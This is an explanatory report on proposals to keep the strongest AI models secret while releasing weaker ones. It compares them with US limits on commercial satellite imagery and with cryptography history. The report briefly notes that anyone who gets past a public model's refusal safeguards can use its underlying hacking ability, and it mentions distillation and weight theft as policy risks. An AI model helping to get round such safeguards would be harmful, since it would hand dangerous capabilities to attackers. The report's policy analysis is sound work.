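# Keeping the most capable AI models secret while releasing weaker versions to the public

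## What a tiered regime is and what it is meant to achieve

Under a tiered regime for artificial intelligence, a government keeps the most capable AI models secret, for itself and the organisations it approves, while companies continue to sell weaker or older models to everyone else. The United States has tried roughly similar arrangements with satellite images, encryption and GPS signals. For AI, the idea is newer and exists mostly as forecasts, partial proposals and a few weeks of improvised restrictions on new American models in June 2026. It is unclear whether a gap between the secret and public models can last, and what it would cost to maintain.

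A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model in early 2025 but no longer is. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the files that store them and enough computing power can run the model, so keeping a model secret requires protecting its weights. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models cannot be recalled afterwards.

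The secret tier consists of the models that only a government and those it approves may use or know in detail. The public tier consists of the models that anyone may buy or download. The capability gap is the difference in what the two tiers can do, measured either in test scores or in months. If every new model goes on sale after a year's delay, the public stays a year behind, but the secret models may be a few points better on a test if progress is slow, or a different kind of tool if it is fast. A government could also set a public ceiling, which is the highest capability it permits in a public model. The gap then grows with each new generation of secret models until someone raises the ceiling.

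It is easy to confuse the release delay with the exclusive lead. The release delay is how long a rule or request holds a finished model back from the public. The exclusive lead is how long nobody outside the secret tier has a model that matches it. Suppose a government takes delivery of a model in January and bars its sale until the following January, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in July. The release delay is twelve months and the exclusive lead is six. From July on, American customers are waiting for something that a rival already has. In general:

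*exclusive lead = the shortest of: the release delay; the time until an outsider builds an equal; the time until someone steals the weights*

A government can fix the release delay by decree. It can only influence the other two.

### Four arrangements that look alike

A classified model, in the strict sense, is one whose weights, or even existence, are a state secret. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may use it, and leaking it is a crime. American officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a model that a company built with its own money does not obviously qualify. The exception is information about nuclear weapons, which the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act treats as classified from the moment anyone creates it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* raises the possibility that the act also covers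 AI models. If so, the government could classify a model that can explain bomb design, but not obviously one that is only very good at hacking. A government that wanted a secret tier would therefore probably have to commission the models itself or get a new law.

In the forum discussion *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, people who work on AI say the US government does not have secret models better than the companies' own, though some people outside the field assume it does. One commenter places the military's across-the-board lead in high technology in the 1960s and 1970s. Their view is opinion rather than evidence, but the companies' spending makes it plausible.

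Selling a model only to approved customers is a more familiar practice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic restricted only its use, and the public knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do.

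An undisclosed model is a finished model that only its developer's staff can use. Every large developer has them, because it takes weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026. The gap can be longer. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back for months more a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*.

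Government editions of commercial models can run on classified networks even when the model itself is publicly available, so they are easy to mistake for secret, more capable models. Cobazpost's *The classified frontier* (2026), a reposted newsletter, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed security officers brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The weights had to be delivered by hand because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection. By then, o3 had been on general sale for about a month.

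In a tiered regime, government rules deliberately keep a secret tier of models ahead of the public one. A classified model qualifies if it is better than anything the public may buy and the rules are meant to keep it so. A government edition does not qualify, because it is no more capable than the public version. Undisclosed models don't qualify either, because they are ahead only while their developers finish work on them, and the government may not have access to them either. Sale to approved customers is harder to classify. It is a launch strategy if a company chooses the customers and plans a general release, but it has most features of a tiered regime if the state chooses them and intends the public to stay behind, even if the model is not classified. The American restrictions of June 2026 came close to this for a few weeks.

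### What the gap is for

The people who want a gap want it for different reasons, and the reasons call for different delays.

A tiered regime appeals to militaries and intelligence agencies because it offers an advantage over other states. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2026 that whoever wins today's technological race will lead tomorrow's world (Enikos, *CIA*, 2026). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency using a model this way would want a long lead over its rivals, ideally one they don't know about.

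Defenders need nearly the opposite. Both owners and attackers can use a model that finds software flaws, so a head start lets owners repair theirs first. Anthropic gave key institutions an early version of Mythos so that they could prepare for its general release, Tom's Hardware reported. On this reasoning, the gap between private and public models should close once the repairs are done. Until then, many people outside government need access, because most of those who maintain banks and power grids are not civil servants. Defense also conflicts directly with espionage. Where Chinese and American networks run the same software, the NSA can no longer exploit a flaw once it is repaired, and the agency is responsible for both defense and espionage.

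The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, puts the most emphasis on denying powerful cyber capabilities to rivals, above all China, and says companies' profits should not come before that. This aim favours delaying public release for as long as possible. But the delay no longer serves it once rivals have comparable capabilities, even if the rule still restricts release at home.

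The reason for having two tiers is to keep a commercial industry alive. A government that cared only about denying access could forbid the models or take over the companies. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover would be impractical because the leading developers are tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals, and seizing them would raise constitutional and compensation questions that no court would settle quickly. It expects the companies to remain privately owned, with classified interfaces. The companies want the delay to be short. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

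### The nuclear comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known account of a secret national effort in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of autonomous hacking, to change opinion in Washington. The leading labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The labs need not be literally nationalised, and he compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His main reasons for a government project were that no startup could keep out Chinese intelligence and that no chief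 executive should command such a weapon.

In his scheme, once the initial danger had passed, the companies would sell peaceful applications and the government would keep the military ones. As precedents, he cited nuclear fission, which began as a government project and then powered private reactors, and Boeing, which built bombers with the military before using the technology for the 707 airliner. In a footnote, he added the part closest to a tiered regime, in which open models "a couple years behind" would continue to spread the benefits.

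Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, though he also called the Project the only sane option. His Boeing example is a weak guide to designing two tiers, because a bomber and an airliner are separate machines, whereas the civilian AI model is the military one with its abilities limited. Anthropic's public model of June 2026, Fable 5, is Mythos with its abilities in hacking, biology and some other fields reduced. A model that writes good code also has most of the ability it needs to find flaws in code. The lag of a couple of years looks doubtful as well. RUSI notes that open-weight models are usually estimated to trail the frontier by months, though it questions the data behind that estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, a public tier of two-year-old models would be much worse than what anyone could download from abroad.

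On 30 June 2026, CIA director Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of frontier AI models to nuclear weapons, but he did not propose to classify any model. Speaking at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, he said it would not be misplaced to describe those capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", and referred to conversations with the president's security and economic advisers. The published text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), is mostly about procurement. New technology had taken the CIA up to 24 months to buy and at least nine more to check for security, and he wanted most purchases done within six months. He also accused adversaries of stealing American advances. A report by the news agency AFP, which appeared in Brazil as Estado de Minas' *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026), put the nuclear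 remark beside that month's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it sound more like a case for secrecy.

Enikos reported that Ratcliffe repeated the comparison in December and said nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage that shaped world politics for decades. But the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Aschenbrenner himself points out in his footnotes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. AI companies build the complete model and have it before any official sees it, which is one reason to agree with Gibbons.

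### Who has asked for it

In the full scheme, a government classifies the strongest models while companies sell weaker ones, and a rule sets the gap in capability between the two. Few people have proposed all three parts.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came closest. In a 2024 interview reported by Data Center Dynamics, he said he suspected that the United States and China would end up with a small number of extremely powerful computers on army bases, surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns, and many weaker systems that were widely available. He was predicting this two-tier arrangement rather than recommending it, and by March 2025 he and two co-authors were arguing against an all-or-nothing race and for broadly distributed research, according to Fortune (2025). A 2026 forum post, *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, likewise predicts that any AI above a certain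 level of general intelligence will end up in a government tier. The Cairo Review also forecasts "classified development streams" as a late stage of growing state control, after mandatory reporting and conditional permission to release.

A congressional advisory commission has called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites that call and draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, considers how to set up and secure a national project. But a state-backed race to build the strongest model does not by itself limit what companies may sell.

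The policies closest to enactment are more limited. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for voluntary early government access to models. Officials may classify the test used to select the models, but the models still go on sale. The America First Policy Institute wants access to begin earlier, as soon as a model matches or beats the best its maker already has. Its three options are to extend the voluntary framework to undisclosed models, to make access compulsory, or to have companies report regularly on what their undisclosed models can do. None of these would create a classified tier. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also does not include a classified tier among its three aims, which are national safety rules, a stronger federal testing centre and broader resilience.

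### What a stable gap would need

A tiered regime would need the number of suppliers to be small, because a government can bind only the developers it can reach, and any capable developer beyond its reach can end the exclusive lead. Aschenbrenner expected two or three leading players, because training would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the methods had become trade secrets. Even the number of suppliers in the United States is uncertain. The America First Policy Institute points out that the government cannot see what Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is doing, because the company has never released a model. RUSI expects restrictions to produce new suppliers abroad, as countries that lose access to American models fund their own or build on Chinese open-weight ones.

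A tiered regime would also work only if others were slow to imitate the secret models. The work companies do to finish a model before release already keeps the public about two months behind, so the lead from a regime has to be appreciably longer than that to be worthwhile. Theft is the quickest form of imitation because it requires no research, and a successful secret tier would be a prime target for it.

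The public version must also limit what outsiders can extract from it. A competitor can query a model millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The public model may also be the secret one with added safeguards, such as training and filters that make it refuse certain requests. Anyone who gets past those safeguards can then use the underlying ability, which was the American government's stated worry about Fable 5.

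Finally, the secret models need funding. Companies recover the cost of training by selling access to their best models, but a secret model has no public customers. Aschenbrenner assumed that Congress would provide the money. If it does not, sales of the public models will have to fund the secret ones, and companies will press for a higher limit on public models' capabilities whenever a foreign competitor offers something better.

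## Limits on the resolution of commercial satellite images

Since the 1990s the United States has limited the sharpness of the satellite images American companies may sell, while its own spy satellites take sharper ones. This is probably the nearest precedent for limiting the capability of AI models released to the public. Officials set a numerical limit on image resolution and had to reconsider it each time foreign companies came close to it.

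### What a sharper image shows

The resolution of a satellite photograph is the distance on the ground that one pixel covers. At 2 m, each pixel averages the light from a square 2 m on a side, so a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about two pixels. Halving the width of a pixel puts four times as many pixels on the car, so seemingly small changes in the resolution limit make a large difference to the detail in an image.

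| Width of one pixel | Pixels on a car | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 | Buildings, runways and large aircraft; a car is a speck |
| 50 cm | 32 | A car as distinct from a truck |
| 25 cm | 130 | A saloon as distinct from a pickup |
| 10 cm | 810 | A car's windscreen; a person, as a blob of about 15 pixels |

WorldView-3, an American commercial satellite launched in 2014, has a resolution of 31 cm. A.J. Clark, who ran a mapping company, wrote in SpaceNews that it would see objects as small as a shoebox, though a shoebox fills only about one pixel at that resolution. An analyst could tell that something was there but not what it was.

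The resolution of American spy satellites is secret. In August 2019 President Trump published a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site, and outside analysts put its resolution at about 10 cm. Physics makes such images expensive. For a telescope in orbit:

*smallest visible detail ≈ 1.2 × wavelength of light × altitude ÷ width of the mirror*

WorldView-3 orbits at 617 km with a 1.1 m mirror, which limits its resolution to about 34 cm in green light, close to what it actually achieves. A resolution of 10 cm from the same height requires a mirror about 3.7 m wide, roughly 1.5 times as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's. A lower orbit allows a smaller mirror, but drag from the thin air there brings the satellite down sooner. For decades no company could afford such a satellite, so part of the gap between government and commercial images was due to cost rather than regulation.

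### From the 1992 act to the 25 cm limit

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 required private operators of imaging satellites to get a licence from the Commerce Department, which issues them through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) notes that no private imaging satellite existed when Congress passed the act. By March 1994, Russia was selling photographs with 2 m resolution from its military satellites, and American companies wanted to enter the market. That month, President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 23 allowed companies to build high-resolution satellites and sell the images abroad. In return, the government kept the right to interrupt sales for reasons of national security or foreign policy, a power known as shutter control.

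Clark dated the 50 cm limit to 2000. NOAA issued the licences, but in his account the security agencies decided what resolution to allow. The limit did not restrict companies at first, because the sharpest commercial satellite of the time, IKONOS, had a resolution of only about 1 m. That changed in 2008, when GeoEye launched a satellite with a resolution of 41 cm. GeoEye gave the US government the full images and degraded them to 50 cm for everyone else. This was a small tiered regime in which one satellite produced both versions, although the government's version had only about one and a half times as many pixels.

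WorldView-3 would have raised that figure to more than two and a half. Its owner, DigitalGlobe, asked in 2013 for permission to sell images at the satellite's full resolution. The Senate Intelligence Committee favoured relaxing the limit because foreign companies might soon offer sharper images. In June 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to a new limit of 25 cm, which would take effect six months after WorldView-3 began operating.

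No foreign company was selling satellite images sharper than 50 cm at that point. Officials dropped the old limit because they expected competition, which came about seven years later. Airbus, the main European supplier, launched the first of its 30 cm Pléiades Neo satellites in 2021. Until then, the sharpest commercial images came from an American company, which could not have sold them under the old limit.

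### A limit pegged to foreign supply

Congress set a separate limit for Israel in 1996. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. The amendment sets no number, so American companies should be allowed to sell more detailed images whenever foreign companies do. But the Commerce Department had to determine what foreign companies were selling, and it kept the limit at 2 m for about two decades. It changed the limit to 40 cm in 2020, after finding that comparable foreign images were readily and consistently available, according to New Space Economy, a trade website.

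The 2 m figure was probably out of date long before then, since France's Pléiades satellites had been producing 50 cm images since 2012. A ceiling pegged to foreign supply stays the same until an official checks the market again, and officials who prefer a low ceiling have no reason to hurry.

### Radar

The limits did the most damage in radar imaging. A radar satellite illuminates the ground with its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. The security agencies were more wary of radar than of photography. In 1998 the government licensed an American company, RDL Space, to build a radar satellite with a resolution of 1 m, but did not allow it to sell images of that quality on the open market, and the satellite never flew. Germany and Italy launched 1 m radar satellites in 2007 and sold the images commercially.

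American licences later became more generous, but they still lagged behind foreign competition. In 2020 they barred radar images finer than 50 cm, while some foreign companies were selling 24 cm images. NOAA's reasoning, which applies to any ceiling, was that American industry could be "no better than tied for first place" if the regulator relaxed the limit only to match foreign companies. Even if it allowed 24 cm images as soon as it learned that foreigners had reached that resolution, American companies could match their rivals but not beat them, and anyone who wanted to sell 20 cm images would have a reason to set up abroad.

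Radar was also an easier technology for newcomers, because it has no equivalent of the large mirror. How finely a radar measures distance depends on the range of frequencies in its pulse:

*smallest detail = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)*

A resolution of 25 cm requires a bandwidth of 600 MHz. Small companies can buy electronics with that bandwidth and put them on a small satellite.

### The availability test of 2020

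NOAA's first reform proposal, in 2019, would have sorted satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by their technical features. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would be classed as high-risk and that the restrictions looked permanent. The final rule, which took effect on 20 July 2020, dropped the risk groups. The Space Review called this change in the industry's favour surprising.

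Under the final rule, the test is whether anyone else can supply "substantially the same" unenhanced data, meaning data that comes straight from the satellite or has had little processing.

| Tier | Who else can supply such data | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers outside NOAA's control, such as foreign companies | The legal minimum; no shutter control |
| 2 | Other American licensees only | The legal minimum, plus shutter control and restrictions on photographing other satellites |
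| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus temporary ones written for that satellite |

Data count as available if someone other than a government can obtain them readily and consistently. This includes free images, such as those from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme. For images of Israel, however, the amendment requires a commercial source. When a foreign supplier can match a Tier 2 satellite's data, the Commerce Department may move the satellite to Tier 1 and drop the extra conditions. Availability is the main criterion, but the Departments of Defense and State can also argue for a different tier on security grounds.

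Tier 1 is based on the reasoning that a restriction cannot prevent harm if the same data are on sale abroad. To support this, NOAA noted that there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, more than 250 further foreign systems had begun operating or were planned, and over 40 other countries had imaging satellites. The agency also conceded that strict American rules had arguably driven some operators overseas.

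The temporary conditions in Tier 3, the most original part of the rule, last one year, normally from the time the satellite starts operating. The department that asked for them can get two one-year extensions if it shows the conditions are still needed. After three years, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request more time, and neither may delegate the decision. The government is supposed to use those years to protect itself, for instance by learning to hide equipment from the new sensor, on the assumption that foreigners will eventually have the sensor too.

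An AI rule could likewise compare a new model with the best one available abroad, although "substantially the same" is harder to judge for a model than for a photograph. Even for satellites, the comparison has to be updated regularly. NOAA put foreign benchmarks into a periodic document, *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023), which should help prevent another figure from becoming outdated as the one for Israel did.

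The time limits mostly worked. On 19 July 2023 the first Tier 3 conditions expired and NOAA removed 39 of them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. NOAA lifted all the temporary conditions then in force on X-band radar, the type most commercial radar companies use. For certain kinds of imaging, it cut the restricted area to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. It kept a few conditions at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must justify them again every year.

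A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had made no compelling case for keeping the remaining conditions. Under the older system, it would not have needed to make a case, because conditions stayed in place until someone removed them. Defense Daily reported that the radar company Umbra, which had been selling 25 cm images, released a 16 cm image once the conditions were gone. The resolution allowed for commercial photographs has also come close to what outsiders think spy satellites can achieve. In 2021, NOAA licensed a startup, Albedo, to sell 10 cm images from a very low orbit.

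### Interrupting sales in wartime

Shutter control lets the government order companies to temporarily stop taking or selling images of a particular area. No administration has formally used it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought exclusive rights to IKONOS images of the country, a tactic that became known as checkbook shutter control. It worked because IKONOS was the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

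By 2026 there were many more satellites, and the government tried a different approach. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within days, news organisations used commercial satellite images to show damage to American bases in the Gulf and conclude that an American missile had probably hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing about 175 people. Many of the images came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose roughly 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day.

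On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began to withhold images indefinitely, going back to about 9 March, but promised to release some case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. It told customers that the government had asked all satellite companies to do this voluntarily. Vantor, DigitalGlobe's successor, said that the government had not contacted it and that it was limiting access under its own long-standing policy (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

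The 2020 rule may be one reason officials asked instead of giving an order. Shutter control no longer applies to Tier 1 satellites, and the Commerce Department can no longer add conditions to a licence on its own after issuing it. But these companies cannot easily refuse a government request, because the government is their main customer, as NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) noted, and defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business.

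Planet's customers turned to other sources, with mixed results. Some bought images from Airbus, for a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Others used Copernicus, whose images have a resolution of about 10 m, which is enough to show a razed town or an oil slick but not what kind of building a missile hit. Jassem says in *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance* that Chinese suppliers also gained attention.

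Because of the restriction, images that Iran had published of its own strikes were the best available record of damage to American bases. The *Washington Post* checked them against older Planet images and Copernicus images, and found 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

The hold probably did little to hinder Iran. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies, and Iran had its own satellite data. News outlets reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China, and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying such images. Some specialists told Reuters that Iran could still be getting commercial images through other countries.

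Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted a two-week delay because he thought it solved the targeting problem. He was not sure that an indefinite hold added anything, and guessed that the real motive was embarrassment. He is probably right about aircraft and vehicles, because they move. A longer hold might still keep Iran from learning which buildings its missiles had missed, but only if nobody else sold it the images.

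The harm to outsiders is easier to see. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while governments are still disputing what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that his team had to qualify its findings more carefully without fresh images.

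The restrictions loosened and tightened with the fighting. *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reported that in early July Planet reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. American operations against Iran resumed that month. In October a reseller wrote in Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had recently shrunk. But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reported that by November restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed.

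Europe also held images back. In July the European Union announced a delay on Copernicus images of the Gulf of Oman at American request, then declared the decision void two weeks later. In late October Bellingcat revealed that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been arriving more than 24 hours late since March. The European Commission then admitted to "restrictive measures" without confirming where they applied, according to Agence France-Presse's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). An American ally thus closed part of the gap in the American restrictions for a while, but China had no reason to restrict its own images.

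### How long the gap lasted

For about six years, from the launch of GeoEye's satellite in 2008 to the relaxation of the rule in 2014, a rule kept the public from getting photographs as sharp as an American company could already produce. No foreign company sold anything better in that time, so the release delay and the exclusive lead were about equally long. For radar, the restriction kept 1 m images off the market for at most nine years, from RDL Space's licence in 1998 to the European launches of 2007. The real delay was shorter, because RDL Space would have needed some years to build its satellite. Limits on American radar continued in some form until 2023, and for most of the 16 years after the European launches they mainly held back American companies.

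While the gap lasted, much of it was due to circumstances that regulators had not created. A satellite that could take sharp images cost hundreds of millions of dollars, few countries could launch one, and the American companies that could build one depended on government contracts and had little reason to fight the limits. For similar reasons, spy satellites have kept their lead over other satellites for much longer than any licence condition lasted. Secrecy about an AI model is more vulnerable to theft, because a rival needs only computers to run stolen weights but would still have to build and launch a spy satellite from stolen plans.

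Foreign governments narrowed the gap by paying for their own satellites. Adrian Norris, an aerospace analyst whom Jassem interviewed, said the United States controlled commercial views from space twenty years ago and shared control with Europe ten years ago. He expects nobody will have complete control five years from now. Small, cheap satellites also changed what customers wanted. Planet's fleet is valuable mainly because it returns to the same places every day, and a limit on resolution doesn't restrict how often satellites take pictures.

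The government still has power over the American companies largely because it is their customer. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that have government contracts. Kevin O'Connell, who directed the Office of Space Commerce when the 2020 rule came out, pointed out that China can easily supply pictures of the same places, NEWSru.co.il reported. Some people in the industry are already trying to avoid American control. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager, co-founded Common Space, a nonprofit that wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups and will need to be based outside American jurisdiction.

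## Separate encryption for government and for commerce

Ciphers, like AI models, are much easier to copy than satellites. In the 1970s the American and British governments knew more about making and breaking ciphers than anyone else. They kept their discoveries secret, which gave them leads of a few months to about sixteen years. The American government also limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell, and those limits were still causing security problems in 2015.

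### What Type 1 certification covers

Encryption scrambles a message using a procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called a key. If the algorithm is good, an eavesdropper who knows it but lacks the key cannot read the message. Banks and web browsers therefore use published algorithms and keep only their keys secret.

The NSA decides which equipment may encrypt classified American information, and Type 1 is the traditional name for equipment that qualifies. The 2010 glossary from CNSS, the government's Committee on National Security Systems, divides encryption products into four types:

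| Type | What it may protect | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | The NSA |
| 2 | Unclassified national security information | The NSA |
| 3 | Other sensitive government or commercial information | NIST, the federal standards agency, or an approved evaluation scheme |
| 4 | Nothing the government needs protected | Only the vendor |

Type 1 machines can use classified or public algorithms, according to Curtiss-Wright's *What is NSA Type 1 Encryption?* (2021), a manufacturer's guide. Certification also covers how people build the machine, supply its keys and look after it. The NSA generates the keys or approves whoever does. A Type 1 machine loaded with a commercial key is allowed to protect only unclassified information. Many of the machines are unclassified, but the government tracks them through an accounting system, and staff must destroy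 the sensitive parts and deface the rest before throwing one away. A CNSS instruction describes an intermediate class of products that may handle secret but not top secret keys.

This attention to hardware and handling makes sense if the NSA is right that more security products fail from mistakes in building or configuring them than from someone breaking the algorithm. It also lets owners recover from theft, since if an enemy captures a Type 1 radio, they can issue new keys and keep using the others. A developer has no similar remedy once someone has stolen an AI model's weights.

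### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people had to share a key before they could write to each other in secret. Armed forces needed vast quantities of keys, and distributing them securely was expensive. In the speech *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan (2016), then director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said this cost prompted his predecessors' most famous discovery. In January 1970, GCHQ's James Ellis proved that secret communication was possible in principle without a shared key. The recipient would give everyone a public key for scrambling messages and keep a private key for unscrambling them.

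Ellis had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks found one at home one evening in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering the primes from their product is much harder. In Cocks's method, the recipient keeps two primes secret and publishes their product.

With the primes 5 and 7, the public number is their product, 35. To send the number 3, the sender raises it to the power 35, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, which is 12. The recipient needs a number that, multiplied by 5, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 6 (one less than 7), and 5 works. Raising 12 to the power 5 and dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to factor 35 first, which is trivial here, but the primes used in practice are hundreds of digits long.

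Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, a memoir that GCHQ released in 1997, gave the dates of the internal reports and of the open papers that repeated their results:

| Discovery | GCHQ report | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976, by Diffie and Hellman | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977, by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 4 months |
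| Two people can agree on a key in public | August 1976 | November 1976, by Diffie and Hellman | 3 months |

The three months in the last row understate the lead, because Malcolm Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it up. The lead was still at most about three years, since he came up with the method after January 1974. None of the leads ended because of a leak. Whitfield Diffie accepts that the two groups made their discoveries in parallel, according to the press account *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

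GCHQ did not admit to any of this until 1997. For the factoring method, the release delay was about 24 years but the exclusive lead was a little over three, so for the other two decades GCHQ was keeping secret only that it had been first.

GCHQ gained little from its lead. The agency told its intelligence allies about Cocks's method but decided not to use it, because it would have required special hardware and still been slow. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalled that he learned outsiders had caught up when he read about their work in *Scientific American*. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) reports that Ellis once told Diffie the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

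The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks secrecy narrowed GCHQ's view of its own invention. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, he pointed out that GCHQ's mathematicians never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Businesses dealing with strangers need them more obviously than armies do. He also said the mathematicians did not see their idea as a way to manage keys, but he was wrong, since Ellis's memoir begins with the armed forces' trouble with keys. A few hundred cleared users of a secret AI model will probably overlook uses that millions of customers would have found, just as GCHQ overlooked signatures.

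### Sixteen years with a secret attack

The longest lead with reliable dates was in breaking ciphers rather than making them. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 and published in full. IBM did not explain some of its design choices, and many people suspected that the NSA, which had advised the company, had hidden a weakness in the cipher.

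Coppersmith (1994), a member of the DES design team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew by 1974 about a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided not to explain the design, because doing so would have revealed the attack and reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

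The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round it mixes in part of the key by flipping some of the bits. This flips the same bits in both messages, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The rounds also use lookup tables that replace six bits with four. These do change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. In one table, a certain input difference leads to one particular output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread would give 2. By multiplying such odds over many rounds, the attacker can predict a likely final difference. When a pair matches the prediction, the attacker can learn something about the key from it.

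IBM's designers made sure that no input difference to any table produced the same output difference more than 8 times in 32, and arranged the cipher so that an attacker had to get past many tables at once. The attack therefore needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted by the target's own machine, which makes it useless in practice. Ciphers whose designers had not known about the attack resisted it less well. FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was among the first to be broken when outsiders discovered the attack.

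The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique in 1988, and Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, reported that the method could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. IBM's lead was therefore about sixteen years. The NSA's may have been longer, since Coppersmith did not reveal when the agency first knew.

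### Key lengths and the machine of 1998

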